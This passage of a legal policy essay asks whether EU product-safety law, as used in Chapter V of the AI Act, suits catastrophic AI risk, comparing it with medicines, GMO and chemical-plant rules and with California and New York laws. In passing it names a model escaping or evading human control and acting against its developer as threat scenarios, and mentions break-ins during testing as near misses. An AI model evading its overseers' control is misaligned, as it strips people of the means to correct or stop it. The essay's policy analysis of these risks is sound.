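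A more stubborn difficulty is that the calculation behind "acceptable" stops working when the harm is very rare and very large. If a toymaker sells a million trains and one in 100,000 leads to an accident, it should expect ten accidents, and reports from parents and hospitals will soon show whether the estimate was right. Now suppose that a model has one chance in 10,000 each year of contributing to a pandemic that kills ten million people:

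10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year.

If the chance is one in a million, the result is ten. Experience cannot show which estimate is correct, because twenty years without a pandemic would be about 99.8% likely under the higher estimate and almost certain under the lower one. The developer could defend either figure.

Kaminski and Selbst also observe that risk regulation tends to assume a technology must be fixed so that people can use it. Under the Code, the company that paid for the training run decides whether to hold the model back. People who would die in a pandemic that the model helped cause may never have used it, so they bear the risk without sharing the benefit. Neighbours of a chemical plant are in the same position, and EU law does not let the plant's owner make the final judgement about their safety.

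### Relying on the maker's own assessment

The New Legislative Framework is based on the principle that a manufacturer with "detailed knowledge of the design and production process" is best placed to assess its product. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote this principle from the 2008 decision and contrast it with medicines law, under which a public authority makes its own assessment before sale. Critics of Chapter V can argue that a developer racing its competitors should not judge whether its model could help kill thousands of people.

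Defenders can fairly reply that a developer knows its model better than anyone else and that qualified outside testers are scarce. Legislators could also add an outside examiner to Chapter V without leaving the product-safety framework, which already uses notified bodies to assess lifts.

Self-assessment works for ordinary products partly because mistakes cost the maker money. A toymaker whose trains injure children pays for recalls, compensation and lost sales, roughly in proportion to the harm. This incentive weakens when the harm exceeds the company's value. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, is worth €100 billion and its model contributes to a disaster that causes €5 trillion in damage. Even if Larkfield went bankrupt, its owners would lose an amount equal to only 2% of the damage, so their financial interest in preventing the disaster is far weaker than society's.

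The same problem weakens the proposal in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) to make liability the main way of regulating AI. The paper argues that product-safety law starts from particular harms and looks for ways to prevent them, and that AI has too many possible harmful outputs for this approach to work. Liability avoids that difficulty for harms such as a wrong credit score, because a court can deal with each one as it arises. But it would do much less to deter a disaster that left the developer insolvent. The case for an independent check before release is therefore stronger for catastrophic risk than for toys or credit scores.

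### Acting after the harm

Recalls, withdrawals and fines usually come after something has gone wrong, and recalling a product would not stop an infectious disease that was already spreading. Kaminski and Selbst write that under the high-risk rules the government mostly monitors and gets involved "only if and after things go wrong".

Product law is also preventive, since its requirements, tests and documentation all come before sale. This is why Kretschmer and colleagues describe the Act as a radical departure from earlier digital policy. Since the 1990s, providers of online services had mostly faced liability only after a breach of the law. They add that societies have seldom restricted a technology in advance, with nuclear technology and human cloning as exceptions. Chapter V follows the preventive part of product law.

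Controls after sale let regulators learn about a product's risks as well as punish violations. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, product law took its modern post-market controls from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. A trial with 5,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one in 50,000. Once millions of people take the drug, doctors report the first cases and the authority changes its advice, so the harm to early patients makes the drug safer for everyone else.

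Most of that feedback is missing for catastrophic risks, because the first case may be the disaster. Near misses are the best substitute, and the break-ins during testing in 2026 were unusually informative examples. Aviation became safer largely by investigating such events. But the reporting duties are weakest for near misses, especially those that happen before release.

### Victims who are not consumers

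EU general product safety law is explicitly about consumers. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which became the 2023 regulation, aims to ensure the "health and safety of consumers", according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346*. But a pandemic or a model that escapes human control would not mainly harm people as consumers.

The objection is wrong about who the law protects. The AI Act belongs to a different branch of product law, which also protects bystanders, and its definition of systemic risk includes risks to society as a whole.

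The objection to using product-safety law for catastrophic risk is stronger when it concerns who causes the harm. Product law usually assumes that customers also want to avoid harm. Its requirement that makers consider foreseeable misuse is meant for people who make mistakes, such as a child who chews a wheel or a worker who removes a guard to save time, and a warning or a better design helps them. A customer who wants a weapon will look for a way around every safeguard, and a clear instruction manual would only make the weapon easier to obtain. The Code addresses this by requiring safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, which makes it closer to security law than to toy safety law. Where a model acts against its developer's wishes, there may be no customer involved.

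Much of the pressure that makes product law work comes from buyers, who complain, return goods and choose safer brands. Someone who buys a model to write software has no reason to notice that it also gives good advice on nerve agents, and the service is no worse for them because of it. The AI Office therefore cannot rely on buyers to identify models that are dangerous in this way.

### Stricter laws on the same treaty article

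EU laws on medicines and genetically modified organisms show that the objections to self-assessment and late remedies do not follow from the choice of Article 114.

Regulation 726/2004, which sets up the EU's central procedure for authorising medicines, rests on Article 114 together with Article 168, the public-health article. A company cannot sell a new cancer drug in the EU until the European Medicines Agency has examined the evidence on its quality, safety and efficacy, which can take up to 210 days of active review, and the Commission has authorised it. Before that, national authorities must authorise each clinical trial in the EU under a separate regulation based on the same two articles, so control begins when the first volunteer takes the drug, years before any sale.

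The EU has just reformed this system. Mondaq explains that the reform replaces the 2004 regulation. Regulation 2026/2648 enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of the reform applies from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

Directive 2001/18 on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment is a closer precedent, because it rests on the internal-market article alone. A company that wants to plant modified maize in an open field, even as an experiment, must assess the environmental risks and obtain written consent from a national authority. It needs another consent to sell the seed. The directive also follows a step-by-step principle, under which developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if the previous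 step justifies it. Work inside a closed laboratory comes under another directive, which rests on the environment article.

The EU's rules on major accidents at chemical plants have a different legal basis and regulate sites rather than products. Directive 2012/18, known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a factory released dioxin in 1976, is based on Article 192, which covers the environment. It applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities, such as ten tonnes of chlorine, whether or not the operator sells anything. Every such site needs a policy for preventing major accidents. Sites with larger quantities must also submit a safety report and prepare emergency plans, and inspectors normally visit them every year. The authorities must stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

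| Regime | Treaty article | What it requires before harm can occur | Who decides whether to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 114 and 168 | Trials, and evidence of quality, safety and efficacy | National authorities before each trial; the Commission before sale |
| Genetically modified organisms | 114 | Environmental risk assessment, step-by-step release, monitoring plan | Public authorities, before a field trial and again before sale |
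| Chemical plants | 192 | Accident-prevention policy; safety report and emergency plans for larger sites | The operator, but authorities must stop a seriously deficient site |
| Chapter V of the AI Act | 114 | Notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

Article 114 therefore allowed legislators to require the Commission's consent before a model's release, much as they did for genetically modified crops, instead of letting developers approve their own models. Legislators could probably also have required consent before a risky test outside a sealed environment, although the link to trade would be weaker for a model that nobody planned to sell.

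### What borrowing from them would involve

Under a system modelled on medicines approval, Larkfield would send its evidence to the AI Office and wait for a decision. The Office would need far more staff, but the lack of agreed tests is a bigger obstacle. Medicines authorities can demand a randomised trial, which gives the drug to patients chosen at random, and most experts accept the results. No test for loss of control is as widely accepted. Without one, an authority would tend either to approve any application that looked carefully documented or to refuse them all.

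The EU's experience with genetically modified crops shows that governments may refuse to authorise a product. In recent years European farmers have grown only one modified crop commercially on any scale, an insect-resistant maize authorised in 1998, largely because national governments could not agree on others. In 2015 legislators let Member States opt out of growing modified crops. Someone who thinks frontier models are extremely dangerous might welcome a similar deadlock for AI, but it would reflect politics as much as evidence about risk.

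A system modelled on Seveso III would better suit the dangers inside a laboratory. The compute threshold resembles a tonnage threshold for chlorine, since both use quantity as a rough sign of danger. Larkfield would have to write a safety report for the site where it trained and tested models, show inspectors how it contained them, and agree an emergency plan with the authorities. These duties would apply whether or not it meant to sell the model. Member States could also adopt stricter rules, which the environment article allows and Article 114 mostly prevents.

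The EU cannot inspect a data centre in California, where Larkfield does most of its work, so a law that regulated sites would cover little beyond Larkfield's Dublin office. Such a law would also need a suitable treaty basis, and the environment article would be hard to apply to software. European authorities gain power over a foreign developer only when it sells in the EU, so applying the Act only to models placed on the EU market is a strength as well as a gap.

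Medicines law shows how far the EU's power over market access can reach. European inspectors visit factories abroad that make drugs for the EU, and a company can rely on a foreign clinical trial only if it met standards equivalent to the EU's. Legislators could similarly make access to the EU market depend on how a developer had contained and tested its models elsewhere, including models it did not sell. Chapter V takes a first step by requiring providers to assess the risks of development. This approach would not affect a company that never wanted European customers, but the largest developers all do.

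### American laws that name catastrophe

California and New York explicitly regulate catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. New York's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harm", defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, but amendments in 2026 adopted California's term and figures, and the law applies from January 2027. Neither definition has a market condition like the EU's, so a deadly attack confined to one city would clearly count. But the two laws' duties are no stricter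 than the EU's. Neither law requires approval before release or sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and both rely on frameworks that developers write themselves. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below what the AI Act allows for a large developer.
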